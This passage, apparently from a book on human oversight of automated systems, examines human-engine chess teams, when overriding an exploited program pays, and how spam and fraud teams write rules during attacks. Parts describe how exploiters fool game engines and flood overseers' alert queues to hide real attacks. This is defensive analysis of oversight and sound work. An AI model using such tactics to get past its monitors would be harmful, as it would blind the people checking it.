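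Defenders of oversight accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. EDPS wants organisations to structure oversight around the limits of both the system and the person. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear responsibilities, training and independent benchmarks, and they expect oversight of some systems to depend on restrictions that people set before the system runs. On this view, Article 14 places demands on whoever builds the system and organises the work, and an organisation can't meet them by appointing somebody to watch a screen. The weakness of this reply is that regulators need a way to check compliance, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the legal criteria are difficult to turn into tests.

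An exploiter also makes oversight harder to assess, because they can target the overseer as well as the system. Someone who can trigger many harmless alerts may teach the overseer to ignore them before the real attack begins. A test that presents only occasional random errors would miss this.

An organisation could measure how well its overseers detect known exploits by planting attacks among ordinary cases and counting how many they catch. With 100 planted attacks, it could estimate the hit rate to within about 10 percentage points, and it could calculate the false alarm rate from the ordinary cases. The attacks should come late in shifts as well as early, because an overseer who catches most of them in the first half hour may miss many more in the second half hour.

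## Overriding single decisions: human and engine teams in chess

An overseer who overrides a system's move is usually overruling a stronger player, which makes sense only if the system is likely enough to be wrong. Since 1998, some chess players have faced this decision in *centaur* teams, in which a human and a chess engine (a program that searches for strong moves) play as one side and the human chooses the moves.

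### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried his own idea, a match in which both players could consult an engine. IBM's team could adjust Deep Blue only between games, but a "centaur" (a human playing with an engine) can correct the engine on any move. Kasparov recounts in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a PC with an engine and a database of a few million games. They tied 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, although six games are too few to be sure.

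In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of humans and engines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters who also used engines. Kasparov credits their win to their skill at making the computers look very deeply into positions, which outweighed the grandmasters' understanding and other teams' greater computing power. In his view, a weak player with a machine beats a strong player with a machine if the weak player has the better process.

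A team can win one tournament by luck, and Kasparov doesn't describe the amateurs' process in enough detail for anyone to copy it. Still, their win suggests that questioning a machine well is a different skill from playing chess well, so an overseer might be useful without being nearly as good as the system.

### Centaurs against engines alone

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines. The freestyle performances, each covering at least 100 moves, came from all eight tournaments in the main freestyle series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. Of the engine performances, 425 came from international computer tournaments of the same years and 424 from long engine matches run by a testing group called CEGT.

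Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse the games and measured three things:

- the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice;
- the average error per move, by Stockfish's evaluation;
- the same error, scaled to allow for players making bigger errors when one side is well ahead.

If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle teams would have filled about half of the top places. On matching moves, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took just under half because the CEGT engines did so well.

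The error measures are a better guide to strength than agreement with Stockfish's moves, since a different move can be just as good. By those measures, the centaurs played almost as well as the engines, and in less time. The CEGT engines had 120 minutes for their first 40 moves, while freestyle teams started with 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game and gained 15 to 30 seconds a move. It is unclear how much the humans contributed, because a team could also use several computers or combine several engines.

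An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 as the judge, and Regan worried that this biased the results because many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4 reduced that problem, but it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did. It could therefore count a correct override as an error if the benefit lay beyond the depth it searched. Regan argues that a weaker judge can still measure the overall quality of play, which is plausible for averages over hundreds of moves. But it's a poor judge of the few moves on which a human rightly overruled the engine.

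### Correspondence chess, where nearly every game is a draw

The best centaurs now play correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. The CCLA, a US correspondence chess club, has compiled the results of the first 32 world championship finals. The figures for the last two finals come from the federation's commissioner, in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) and Tani's report for 2026.

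| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 | 90% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
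| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th | since 2024 | about 57 finished | all | 100% |

ICCF's own results table, *World Championship 29 Final*, confirms that 13 games were decisive that year. Aleksandr Dronov won the title with three wins and 13 draws.

Real wins have become even rarer than they appear from the recent figures. According to *32nd ICCF WC Statistics*, a forum post on Chess.com, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Of the 120 games he did not play in, 116 were draws, or 97 percent. The only ten wins in the 33rd final were awarded because Dronov died during the tournament. The ten players who received them had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title.

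A draw rate near 100 percent can't show whether the humans matter. They may add nothing, or all the finalists may add enough to avoid losing. Either way, differences between the finalists no longer decide games.

### Does the human still add anything?

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, believes that humans still plan better than engines when the pawns are locked. In an interview with Carter (2023), *GM Jon Edwards*, he called computers "miserable planners". His main example is his game against Sergey Osipov in that final. According to Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he wanted to make Osipov advance one pawn, step by step, until White could break through on the other side of the board. One of those steps took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. Edwards tried another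 plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

The game shows a human pursuing a very long-range plan, but it doesn't show the plan winning. One of Edwards's two wins in the final came from a clerical error. He is pessimistic about the future. He says that neural-network engines, which learn to evaluate positions, changed everything within about two years, and that long manoeuvres in fixed structures may be the main hope left for humans.

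Computing power seems to matter too, up to a point. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards attributes Russia's poor result in a team championship mainly to sanctions, which kept its players from obtaining high-performance computers. But three of the ten players who shared the 33rd title, in a final that began in November 2022, were Russian. Wolff Morrow, ranked ninth in the United States, was still using a computer from 2008 when Nastasio interviewed him for *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018).

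Morrow told Nastasio that a player who copied the engine could reach a decent rating but not the top. He plays out the engine's suggestions, looks at the resulting positions, and then goes back to have the engine analyze moves outside his own and the engine's initial candidates. He keeps notes on candidate moves by type, such as pawn moves or knight moves. He doesn't always choose the move with the highest evaluation. In a comment under the interview, a reader claims that chess ability hardly matters for this work and that Anson Williams, one of the best centaur players, was rated only 1600, about the level of an ordinary club player.

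Morrow's forecast about draws has held up better than his forecast about learning programs. He expected draws to become the usual result, and the first final without a win over the board began four years later. He also doubted that learning programs like DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero could catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases, but five years later Edwards described learned evaluation as the main reason winning had become so hard.

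Players on the chess site Lichess disagree about the value of human piloting in a thread called *ELO rating*. One says it is essential in the opening, where engines can't search far enough, and points to the decisive games that still occur in qualifying tournaments. Another replies with one of those games, in which Black recaptured a knight with the wrong piece. Even a weak engine immediately found the only good move, and the move played worsened Black's position by the equivalent of about six pawns. The critic blames a human for interfering with the engine, which may be right, but the player could also have entered the wrong move by accident.

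The direct test would be a long match between a human-engine team and the same engine playing alone on the same hardware. One participant in the thread suggests joining ICCF tournaments and playing whatever move Stockfish chooses after three minutes. He expects every game to be a draw, but doesn't know anyone willing to make the effort.

From the normal starting position, that test would probably reveal little. Engine tournaments solve this problem by starting from unbalanced openings in which White is about equally likely to win or draw. Opponents play each opening twice, once from each side. If a centaur won as White and drew as Black, either the centaur found a win that the engine missed or the engine failed to hold a draw. Over 50 or 100 openings, a consistent human contribution would show up.

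### Programs that choose between engines

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* that the human's main job was always to choose which program to trust when programs disagreed, not to supply chess judgement. This stopped being worthwhile as engines grew stronger. Choosing between them became useful again when engines with very different designs appeared, but a program now makes the choice.

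Cowen quotes a report on work by Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained to play in a different style. When one approach got stuck, the program turned to another. The combination beat AlphaZero alone and did better on chess puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose, which ordinary engines can have trouble solving.

A program like this doesn't get tired and can check every move, so it avoids human lapses of attention. But it doesn't protect against a weakness that all its members share. For example, KataGo and other Go programs misjudged the same kind of ring, and a person who knew about rings could have overruled them all.

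### When an override pays

Suppose a right override saves *G* percentage points of winning chance, a wrong one costs *C* points, and a share *q* of overrides are right. The average override gains *qG* − (1 − *q*)*C*, so overriding pays when

*q* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If a wrong override loses 2 points and a right one saves 90, the overseer comes out ahead when more than 2 in 92 overrides, or about 2.2 percent, are right.

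This sounds easy, but *q* depends on how common exploits are as well as on the overseer's skill. Let *b* be the share of positions in which the system is falling for an exploit, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Then

*q* = *Hb* / (*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*))

The table shows the results for an overseer who flags 80 percent of exploits and 5 percent of normal positions, and overrides every time.

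| Share of positions that are exploits | Right overrides per 1,000 positions | Wrong overrides per 1,000 positions | Share that are right | Average effect of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% | loses 0.5 points |
| 1 in 20 | 40 | 47.5 | 46% | gains 40 points |

The overseer makes about the same number of mistakes in both cases, but overriding helps in the second because there are far more exploits to catch. With these rates, overriding does more good than harm only when exploits occur in more than about one in 720 positions. An overseer should therefore establish that an attack is under way before starting to override.

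Sometimes one result is enough to establish this. The Go program discussed earlier loses 1 percent of its ordinary games and 95 percent of its games against an exploiter. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a new opponent is an exploiter, and that one position in 20 in an exploiter's games is an exploit. Then one position in 1,000 overall is an exploit, and the overseer should leave the program alone. If the program loses the first game, the chance that the opponent is an exploiter rises to 66 percent. About one position in 30 in the next game is then an exploit, and the overseer should act. If the program wins the first game, the chance falls to 0.1 percent, and the overseer has even less reason to interfere.

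The overseer doesn't have to choose between overriding on every suspicion and never overriding. They can also demand stronger evidence before an attack and accept weaker evidence during one. An override pays when the position's appearance is at least

(1 − *b*)*C* / *bG*

times as likely in an exploit as in normal play. With the numbers above, that is 22 times when one position in 1,000 is an exploit, and 0.42 times when one in 20 is. During an attack, then, the overseer should override even in some positions that look more normal than suspicious.

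In the signal detection model used earlier for attention, an 80 percent hit rate with 5 percent false alarms corresponds to a sensitivity of about 2.5. Before an attack, an overseer with that sensitivity does best with a threshold at which they override in only 0.6 percent of normal positions and still catch half of the exploits. During an attack, they do best with a lower threshold, at which they override in about 19 percent of normal positions and catch 94 percent of exploits. People who have grown reluctant to raise an alarm after months of watching a reliable system would have to change their habits quickly.

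This analysis treats each position as a separate decision. In a real game, several exploited positions may belong to the same attack, and the overseer can save the game only once. One override may also be too few, as in the Go race that took three moves to win. In that case, the gain of 90 points comes from the whole sequence.

The loss from a mistaken override also varies a great deal. If the system is so far ahead that a wasted move loses 0.1 points, the overseer needs to be right only about once in 900 overrides. An overseer watching KataGo during the cyclic attack was in roughly this position. In a level chess game between strong engines, a bad move can turn a certain draw into a certain loss. If a draw counts as half a win, that move loses 50 points, and the overseer would have to be right 36 percent of the time.

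Before overriding the system, the overseer can enter the move they have in mind and see how far the system's estimate falls. During an exploit that estimate may be badly wrong, but the harm from a wrong override matters only when there is no exploit, and then the estimate should be reliable. The overseer can therefore reject any move that the engine rates as disastrous, unless they have strong evidence of an exploit. This check would have caught the knight recapture on Lichess.

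### Positions that engines misjudge

Strong players knew how to mislead chess programs long before modern engines. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and escaped from trouble in one game by tricking the machine into accepting a sacrifice it should have refused. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games against the program Deep Fritz by playing quietly for long-term advantages beyond its search, though the match ended 4–4.

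The best-known remaining weakness of chess engines involves the *fortress*, a position in which the side with less material has a defence that the other side can never break. An engine with an extra pawn and many safe moves may evaluate such a position as winning, although a person can see that none of those moves makes progress.

Edwards describes a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas in which the engines of the time and a leading opening book favoured castling on move 21. Castling would have led to an ending with an extra pawn, but Black could have drawn it by blocking the dark squares to form a fortress. Edwards moved a rook instead, reached a different ending and won. He had to overrule the engine before the fortress existed, because afterwards no move would have helped. As with the cyclic attack, the chance to intervene may pass long before the engine's evaluation changes.

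A losing opponent could exploit the engine by steering each game into a fortress. This would turn the engine's wins into draws, so a correct override would save about half a win instead of nearly a whole one. If a correct override gains 50 points and a wrong one loses 2, the overseer would have to be right 3.8 percent of the time to break even.

Current engines have closed part of this gap. Endgame *tablebases* list the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, so an engine that consults one can't misjudge a fortress that small. The engine must judge larger fortresses itself. Edwards says that his two older wins were beyond the engines of the time, and that neural networks have since made such wins much harder to find. He doesn't report how a newer engine evaluates the blocked ending. The improvement that Zahavy and colleagues saw on Penrose's puzzles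 suggests that AlphaZero alone had trouble with unusual positions, partly because it relied on a single style of play.

An overseer who is not a strong player can still test for a fortress by having the engine play both sides of a copy of the game for another 40 or 50 moves. If the advantage is real, the evaluation should rise or the engine should win material. If the evaluation stays at two pawns and the pieces shuffle back and forth, the position is probably a fortress. The test can fail if the winning plan is very long, like the one Edwards tried against Osipov, but it takes little effort when there is time to run it.

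### How far the comparison holds

Centaur tournaments measure whether a human makes a team stronger against opponents with similar equipment, but an overseer needs to know whether a human can catch it when somebody tricks the engine. Suppose the human saves 90 points of winning chance in one game out of 200, when the engine falls for a trick, and loses the team 0.45 points in each of the other 199 by interfering. The gains and losses almost cancel, so a tournament would show almost no benefit from the human. If an exploiter used the trick in every game, the same human would add 90 points a game.

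A human who strengthens a team by preparing openings may not help it against a trick they have never seen. The amateurs who won in 2005 knew how to question their computers, but their opponents weren't exploiting one known weakness game after game.

Correspondence players do set traps, however. Morrow studies an opponent's past games and looks for lines they haven't tested properly. In 2017 Edwards played a prepared surprise on move 12 against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion. At first glance, and in a shallow search, Black seemed to win a piece, and the flaw appeared only several moves later. Lobanov had an engine and plenty of time, but went into the line and lost. A human with an engine can therefore miss a trap that exploits shallow search. We can't tell from one game how often this happens, and the surprise would be much less effective once other players had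 seen it.

Centaurs also have the advantage of choosing every move themselves. A person who works through alternatives on each turn is less likely to lose focus than one who watches a program play well for hours. Centaur results therefore probably overstate how well a passive overseer would do with the same skill and equipment.

The time per move differs even more. The 29th world final allowed 50 days for every 10 moves, or 5 days a move. Some newer events, such as ICCF's *Horst Rittner Team Tournament Final Board 3*, give each player 50 days at the start and add 5 days for each of the first 50 moves, or 6 days a move over those 50 moves. Freestyle teams had between 105 and 165 seconds a move in a 40-move game. Correspondence players therefore have thousands of times as long, which is enough to follow Morrow's whole routine on every move.

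It isn't clear how much the extra days help, because the engine also searches more deeply in that time, which leaves fewer errors for the human to find. According to the Lichess thread, Dronov proposed shorter time limits to avoid finals in which every game is a draw. He presumably expected more mistakes at a faster pace, but those mistakes could come from the humans as easily as from the engines.

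The freestyle results suggest that two minutes is enough for a practised team to compare a few engines and have one search a suspicious line more deeply. An overseer of a Go program at 30 seconds a move has less time for each decision but can spread the work over many moves, since the cyclic attack builds slowly. A fraud analyst can't override a payment that clears in a second or two, but can set rules in advance that override the system and decline certain payments.

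## Changing the rules during an attack: spam and payment fraud

When an analyst updates a rule, software applies that override to every matching case, so the analyst can decide in an hour how to treat the next million posts or payments. Spam and fraud teams do this routinely, so they provide the best evidence of people changing an automated system's behaviour while someone is exploiting it.

A rule has a condition and an action that the software takes when the condition holds. The simplest example in Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014) is a rule that refuses any tweet containing a spam link. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes payment systems in which a trained model scores each purchase for risk. Rules then combine the score with other facts to accept the purchase, decline it, or alert an analyst, who decides. A rule can therefore decline a purchase that the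 model scored as low-risk or accept one that it scored as high-risk.

### One rule from start to finish

Suppose about 200 people an hour normally change their display name on a social network. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, an analyst sees the number jump to 3,000. A member of Facebook's response team wrote that the attacks of 2011 usually started on Friday night and were well under way by the time staff opened their computers on Saturday.

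The analyst lists the events behind the burst and looks for something the accounts share. Most are less than a day old, and nearly all of those link to one of three T-shirt shops. The analyst drafts a condition and runs it against past traffic, adding one requirement at a time:

| Condition | Matches in the last hour | Matches in the whole of the week before |
|---|---|---|
| The account changed its display name | 3,000 | 33,600 |
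| It also opened less than a day ago | 2,780 | 1,680 |
| It also links to one of the three shops | 2,700 | 3 |

The week before the attack should contain almost no attackers, so it provides many normal cases that nobody had to label. The first condition would catch 200 innocent people an hour, the second 10, and the third about one every two days. The third catches about 97 percent of the roughly 2,770 attacking accounts, missing around 70.

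A condition that matches no normal cases in past traffic can still cause many false alarms. If it was tested on *n* normal cases, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. The social network Bluesky handles more than 45 million events a day, according to ROOST (2026), the organisation behind the rule software that Bluesky uses. At that volume, a condition that matched none of 10,000 past events could produce 13,500 false alarms a day. Past traffic also doesn't include new innocent cases, such as customers of an honest shop that opened this morning.

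The analyst can reduce this risk by first deploying the rule with an action that affects nobody. Another of Twitter's example rules finds accounts blocked by people they had mentioned less than a day earlier, and only records them for analysis. If the T-shirt rule records 50 accounts and the analyst finds that all 50 are spam, the share of innocent accounts among its matches is probably below 6 percent. The analyst can then change the action to blocking.

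Where the rule runs determines how many people see the spam. Twitter's Scarecrow system checked each tweet before it appeared and could refuse it or make the sender solve a puzzle. Scarecrow had to be quick, so rules that needed slow lookups ran in a second system, Sniper, which examined content already on the site. Other jobs ran periodically over long stretches of data. The T-shirt rule needs only an account's age, its recent changes and its links, so it could probably run before anything appears.

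Suppose the rule's matches then fall from 2,700 an hour to 40. The attacker may have given up or switched to a fourth shop. If the original chart still shows 3,000 display-name changes an hour, the attacker has switched. If those have fallen too, the analyst needs a signal that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. Facebook, for example, monitored negative reactions across the whole site, such as declined friend requests and messages reported as spam.

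Facebook's responder learned that attackers often reacted quickly to a new defence, sometimes within hours. In one attack, a website for Russian brides created fake accounts to advertise itself. Facebook had already become good at shutting down such accounts before they sent any friend requests. Instead of sending requests, these accounts commented on public threads in the hope that other people would befriend them. The responder had to adjust the defences often to disable them all.

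Some changes hinder attackers more than others. The free-iPad scam described earlier did not rely on a flaw that Facebook could repair, because users pasted the code into their browsers themselves. But by the end of 2011, Facebook had blocked it well enough that attackers switched to persuading people to install a malicious browser extension. That requires more effort from each victim, so fewer people are likely to do it.

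### Why a rule can come before a model

A model learns which features matter by comparing examples, and at the start of an attack there may be only a handful. Suppose a model uses 10,000 yes-or-no features, each present in half of all accounts for reasons unrelated to spam. Given five examples of a new kind of spam, about 312 of those features will appear in all five by coincidence, since 10,000 ÷ 2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 312. The five examples aren't enough to distinguish these features from the ones that matter. An analyst who considers only ten plausible features will see, on average, about one misleading coincidence every three attacks.

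With 20 examples, coincidences of this kind nearly disappear. But 20 new cases among 100,000 old frauds are only 0.02 percent of the fraud examples, so ordinary retraining will barely change the model unless engineers give the new cases extra weight. Retraining also requires labels. The T-shirt attack provides thousands of examples, but the model can't learn from them until somebody labels them as spam. The analyst labels them all at once by recognising the shops.

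The rule's advantage is temporary because a model that weighs thousands of features is harder to evade. The two therefore work best in sequence, with the rule holding back the attack and the cases it catches then used to train the model.

### From days to minutes

For many years, the slowest step was often putting a finished rule into operation. At Twitter, changing, testing and releasing code took hours or days. Twitter reports that BotMaker cut the reaction time to minutes, because staff could write rules in a readable language without changing the underlying program, and edits took effect in seconds.

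Twitter's own figures also show a 40 percent fall in its main measure of spam after BotMaker launched, and a 55 percent fall when it began to check tweets before they appeared. The 55 percent fall came from checking tweets earlier, so it doesn't show how much the faster rule changes helped. Twitter had a particular need for speed because it let outside developers connect their software to the site, and spammers could use the same connections to get almost all the information available to its defences.

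Facebook's rule engine, Sigma, processed more than a million requests a second and had to respond to each before the user's action took effect. Stopping it to install a new rule would have left the site undefended. Facebook's engineers report that Sigma instead loaded new rules while it was running and applied them to each new request. Requests already in progress finished under the old rules, which Sigma discarded once no request was using them. A new rule reached production within minutes.

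Fast release also lets mistakes spread fast, so Facebook added safeguards. It writes its rules in Haskell, a language that prevents one rule from accidentally interfering with another, and its system rejects any rule with certain kinds of programming error. Sigma aborts any request that uses too much memory, so one bad rule can't slow down the others. These measures protect Sigma from crashing, but an analyst can still write a valid rule that blocks innocent users, so Facebook's engineers also test rules against real data as they write them.

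Bluesky's previous rule engine, AutoMod, had no visual interface, so an analyst who had worked out how to stop an attack had to wait for an engineer to write the change in code. Analysts investigated in separate third-party products that offered only fixed fields. They couldn't search for a suspicious network address directly, so they had to choose a type of event, filter it for suspicious behaviour, and then look at the addresses in the results.

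ROOST reports that analysts using its software, Osprey, search for any address or account and write the rules themselves. One rule that Bluesky uses against T-shirt spam is about 20 lines long, and ROOST says colleagues who have never programmed can read it. The rule labels an account as a spammer if the account is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list, and uses a known spam domain. Many rules can use the same list, so an analyst can update them all by editing it, but a mistake in the list will also affect them all.

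Bluesky's team wrote 22 rules a month with Osprey, compared with 13 before. This suggests that removing the engineer helped, but Bluesky also grew from about 15 million users to 39 million in less than a year, and a larger network probably attracts more spam. ROOST also has an interest in the result, and it reports neither the false alarm rate nor the time from the start of a burst to a working rule. Osprey's rules trigger more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day, so an error rate of even 1 percent would mean about 1,000 mistakes a day.

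Releasing rules faster eventually makes little difference. Suppose an analyst takes two hours to notice an attack, one hour to diagnose it and 24 hours to get a rule released. Cutting the release to five minutes reduces the total from 27 hours to just over three. A further cut to five seconds saves less than 3 percent of the remaining time. Amdahl's law applies here again, because the analyst's work now takes up nearly all of the time. Further gains have to come from noticing and diagnosing attacks faster, and Osprey's charts and searches should help most with those steps.

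### X's spam wave of July 2026

X, formerly Twitter, gave a rare public account of this work in July 2026. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to post automatic replies. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026), he wrote about a day later that X had mitigated the attack that night and that users' feeds would improve over the next 6 to 12 hours. Bier said the company's usual turnaround was 12 to 18 hours.

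The day is counted from the public announcement, but the accounts must have been active before that, so the full detection delay is unknown. Bier said that such a problem would have lasted for months at the old Twitter, which seems to contradict Twitter's claim to react within minutes. The two figures may measure different things, since a team can write a rule minutes after it understands an attack and still take months to notice the attack or give it priority.

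Bier also described a spammer who had changed method 40 times in six months, or about once every four and a half days, each time after X blocked the last one. If X took 12 to 18 hours to block each method, the spammer got through about 11 to 17 percent of the time. By this estimate, X was doing well in terms of the four-phase cycle, but the spammer evidently still found it worth continuing.

Filippo Menczer, who studies bots at Indiana University, told Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* that removing 42,000 accounts was probably "a tiny drop in the ocean", since Twitter used to suspend more than that in an average week. Spammers can replace accounts, so blocking the method those accounts used may have had a larger effect, but X has published no measure of it. One user also reported that X had wrongly labelled his account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for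 a review.

### Payment fraud: PayPal's early years

PayPal discovered in 2000 that a new payment company can lose large sums to fraud before it has any record of it. In Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), a recorded talk, the founders say that people had warned them about chargebacks, but they saw none in the first six months and concluded that people were basically honest. The disputes hadn't arrived yet, an extreme case of label delay. By June 2000 the company was losing about $12 million a month to fraud.

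Thieves automated much of the fraud with programs that opened accounts, charged stolen cards and moved the money to accounts they could withdraw from. Max Levchin, PayPal's co-founder and chief technical officer, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *PayPal* that one fraudster found his email address and wrote several times a week to explain how he had beaten the latest defence. When PayPal renamed the fields on its sign-up form to disrupt the programs, the fraudster replied that they still worked and had created 20,000 accounts that day. Levchin says the company tried hundreds of ideas that didn't work.

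PayPal stopped him with one of the first CAPTCHAs, a puzzle that asks people to read distorted letters. A fraudster can adapt to a renamed form field with a few minutes of editing, but reading distorted letters was a hard problem for computers at the time. Levchin tested the puzzle on commercial text-reading software before he released it. New accounts immediately fell by half, which matched PayPal's estimate that half of them were fraudulent.

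That gave PayPal an answer within hours, whereas chargebacks would have taken weeks. But it is only indirect evidence that the puzzle stopped the right people, because some honest customers may have given up on it too. Levchin also told the story more than 20 years after the event.

PayPal later built tools that looked for patterns in the movement of money, including a transaction monitoring system named IGOR, according to Commoncog's *PayPal*. The founders say that fraud fell from well above 1 percent of payment volume to about 0.27 percent by January 2004. They describe a race in which PayPal developed new defences while Russian criminals developed new ways to steal. As the criminals improved, they also wiped out PayPal's competitors. The founders kept the details of their tools secret, so their account doesn't show how much of the drop in fraud came from quick rule changes.

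By about 2016, PayPal had clearly divided the work between people and software. American Banker reports that PayPal's analysts studied real cases behind fraud alerts, worked out how honest customers and thieves would each behave, and fed those scenarios to the company's models. A simple rule might flag any account used from five different network addresses within five days. But one customer who fit that pattern was a pilot buying presents for his family while he travelled. Once analysts had added this kind of case to the models, the software could check whether the addresses belonged to airport Wi-Fi networks and whether the customer's device was at those airports.

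PayPal said this collaboration halved its false alarm rate, but did not give the rate itself. It had not reduced its fraud staff. The software freed them to look for new kinds of fraud, which the models could then learn.

This search often begins with records that don't look like fraud. In Team Cymru's *PayPal's Blake Butler on Finding Fraud Signals in Uncleaned Data*, Butler, who leads PayPal's fraud intelligence team, describes several such signals, including a sudden rise in traffic to an old, little-used part of the site and phone numbers that don't match the place where a customer opened the account. These can reveal that criminals are testing stolen passwords before they take any money. Butler's team looks for them in raw data, and cleaning out odd-looking records could remove the evidence too.

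### The review queue

A rule that sends alerts to analysts uses up their time, and there is only so much of it. Suppose a bank has five analysts, each of whom reviews 12 payments an hour on average, so the team can handle 60. If alerts arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average wait before an analyst starts on a payment is

wait = *P* / (capacity − alerts per hour)

where *P* is the chance that all five analysts are busy when the alert arrives. The wait rises slowly at first and then very quickly:

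| Alerts per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 45 | 2 minutes |
| 55 | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 18 minutes |
| 59 | 58 minutes |
| 75 | Grows by 15 minutes every hour |

A team that can review 60 alerts an hour and usually gets 45 can still keep up if a new rule adds 12, but the wait becomes nine times as long. If the rule adds 30, the team falls behind. After four hours, 60 payments are waiting and a new alert waits an hour. When the attack ends and alerts return to 45 an hour, the team can clear only 15 payments an hour from the backlog, so it needs another four hours to catch up.

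The queue uses up the intervention window. In the earlier example, the bank would send a stolen transfer after 30 minutes. At 75 alerts an hour, the wait alone reaches 30 minutes after two hours, so the analyst would open the case too late to stop the transfer. The bank could hold payments for longer, but the law may limit this, and honest customers would have to wait too.

Whoever runs the queue can often do better by dropping weak alerts than by working faster. Suppose the 75 alerts come from these rules:

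| Rule | Alerts per hour | Share that are fraud | Frauds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Rule A | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Rule B | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Rule C | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |

If analysts take payments in order of arrival and the bank releases those that wait too long, a fifth of the alerts go unreviewed and about 3.4 frauds an hour get through. Pausing rule C lets through only 0.4 an hour, and the wait stays at about ten minutes. The bank could instead have the new rule decline payments outright. That would stop 12 frauds an hour without using any analyst time, but it would also refuse 18 honest payments an hour. This may be worth it for an evening if the losses are large and customers can easily try again or call the bank.

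An exploiter can also flood the queue with alerts and hide a real theft among them. If the team already receives 45 ordinary alerts an hour, 16 more will overload it. Analysts who notice that a rule has suddenly begun to produce many harmless alerts should therefore pause it and investigate why.

The best measurements of alert workload come from a neighbouring field, where teams watch computer networks for intruders. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied the rules one such team used for two of its customers over 390 days. The rules produced about 30 million alerts, and the team reported 42 incidents, roughly one for every 700,000 alerts. Reading them all at one minute each would have taken about 160 people working full-time every day. The team faced fewer than 30 million, because that total includes alerts from some of the noisiest rules, which it had switched off.

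A few rules caused most of the trouble. The team had some 290,000 rules, and only 791 of those meant to prompt an investigation produced any alert at all. About 80 percent of those 791 raised less than one alert a day. The researchers then compared rules with similar targets to see what made some of them noisier:

- Among nine rules for attacks on Log4j, a widely used piece of software, those that limited repeat alerts produced 99 percent fewer unnecessary ones.
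- In the same group, rules that required evidence of a successful attack produced 36 percent fewer than rules that also reacted to failed attempts.
- In a larger group covering other attacks, rules that looked for the malicious action itself produced about 80 percent fewer than rules that looked for something merely associated with it.
- In several groups, broader rules intended to catch variations of an attack produced more unnecessary alerts.

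An analyst who applied these lessons to the noisiest rules cut alerts from those rules by 98 percent, or 167,245, in 27 days of live use. On a standard set of recorded attacks, the rewritten rules caught the same successful attacks as the originals, but they no longer flagged failed attempts, which is a loss for a team that wants early warning.

### Rules that age and collide

Emergency rules tend to stay in place after the emergency. A rule that declines purchases from one shop may stop fraud for a weekend, then block only honest customers once the thieves have moved on. Aparício and colleagues illustrate this with an alert rule that catches mostly fraud when an analyst adds it but eventually flags only legitimate payments.

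Checking each rule separately isn't enough to find the bad ones, because rules interact. A payment can trigger several at once, and the system follows the one with the highest priority. Suppose a bank has these rules:

| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The customer is on the trusted list | Accept |
| 5 | The payment is above $1,000 | Alert |
| 1 | The model's risk score is low | Accept |

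A thief who takes over a trusted customer's account can spend $5,000 without raising an alert. If an analyst responds by adding a rule that declines such payments but gives it priority 7, nothing will change, because the rule that approves trusted customers applies first. If the analyst removes the trusted list instead, every large payment by a trusted customer will go to the review queue, because the second rule, though unchanged, now decides payments that never used to reach it.

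Blacklists link rules in ways that are harder to see. One rule may add the email address behind a suspicious payment to a blacklist, while another declines any payment from an address on the list. If somebody switches off the first rule because it catches little fraud by itself, the blacklist gets no new addresses and the second rule gradually becomes useless.

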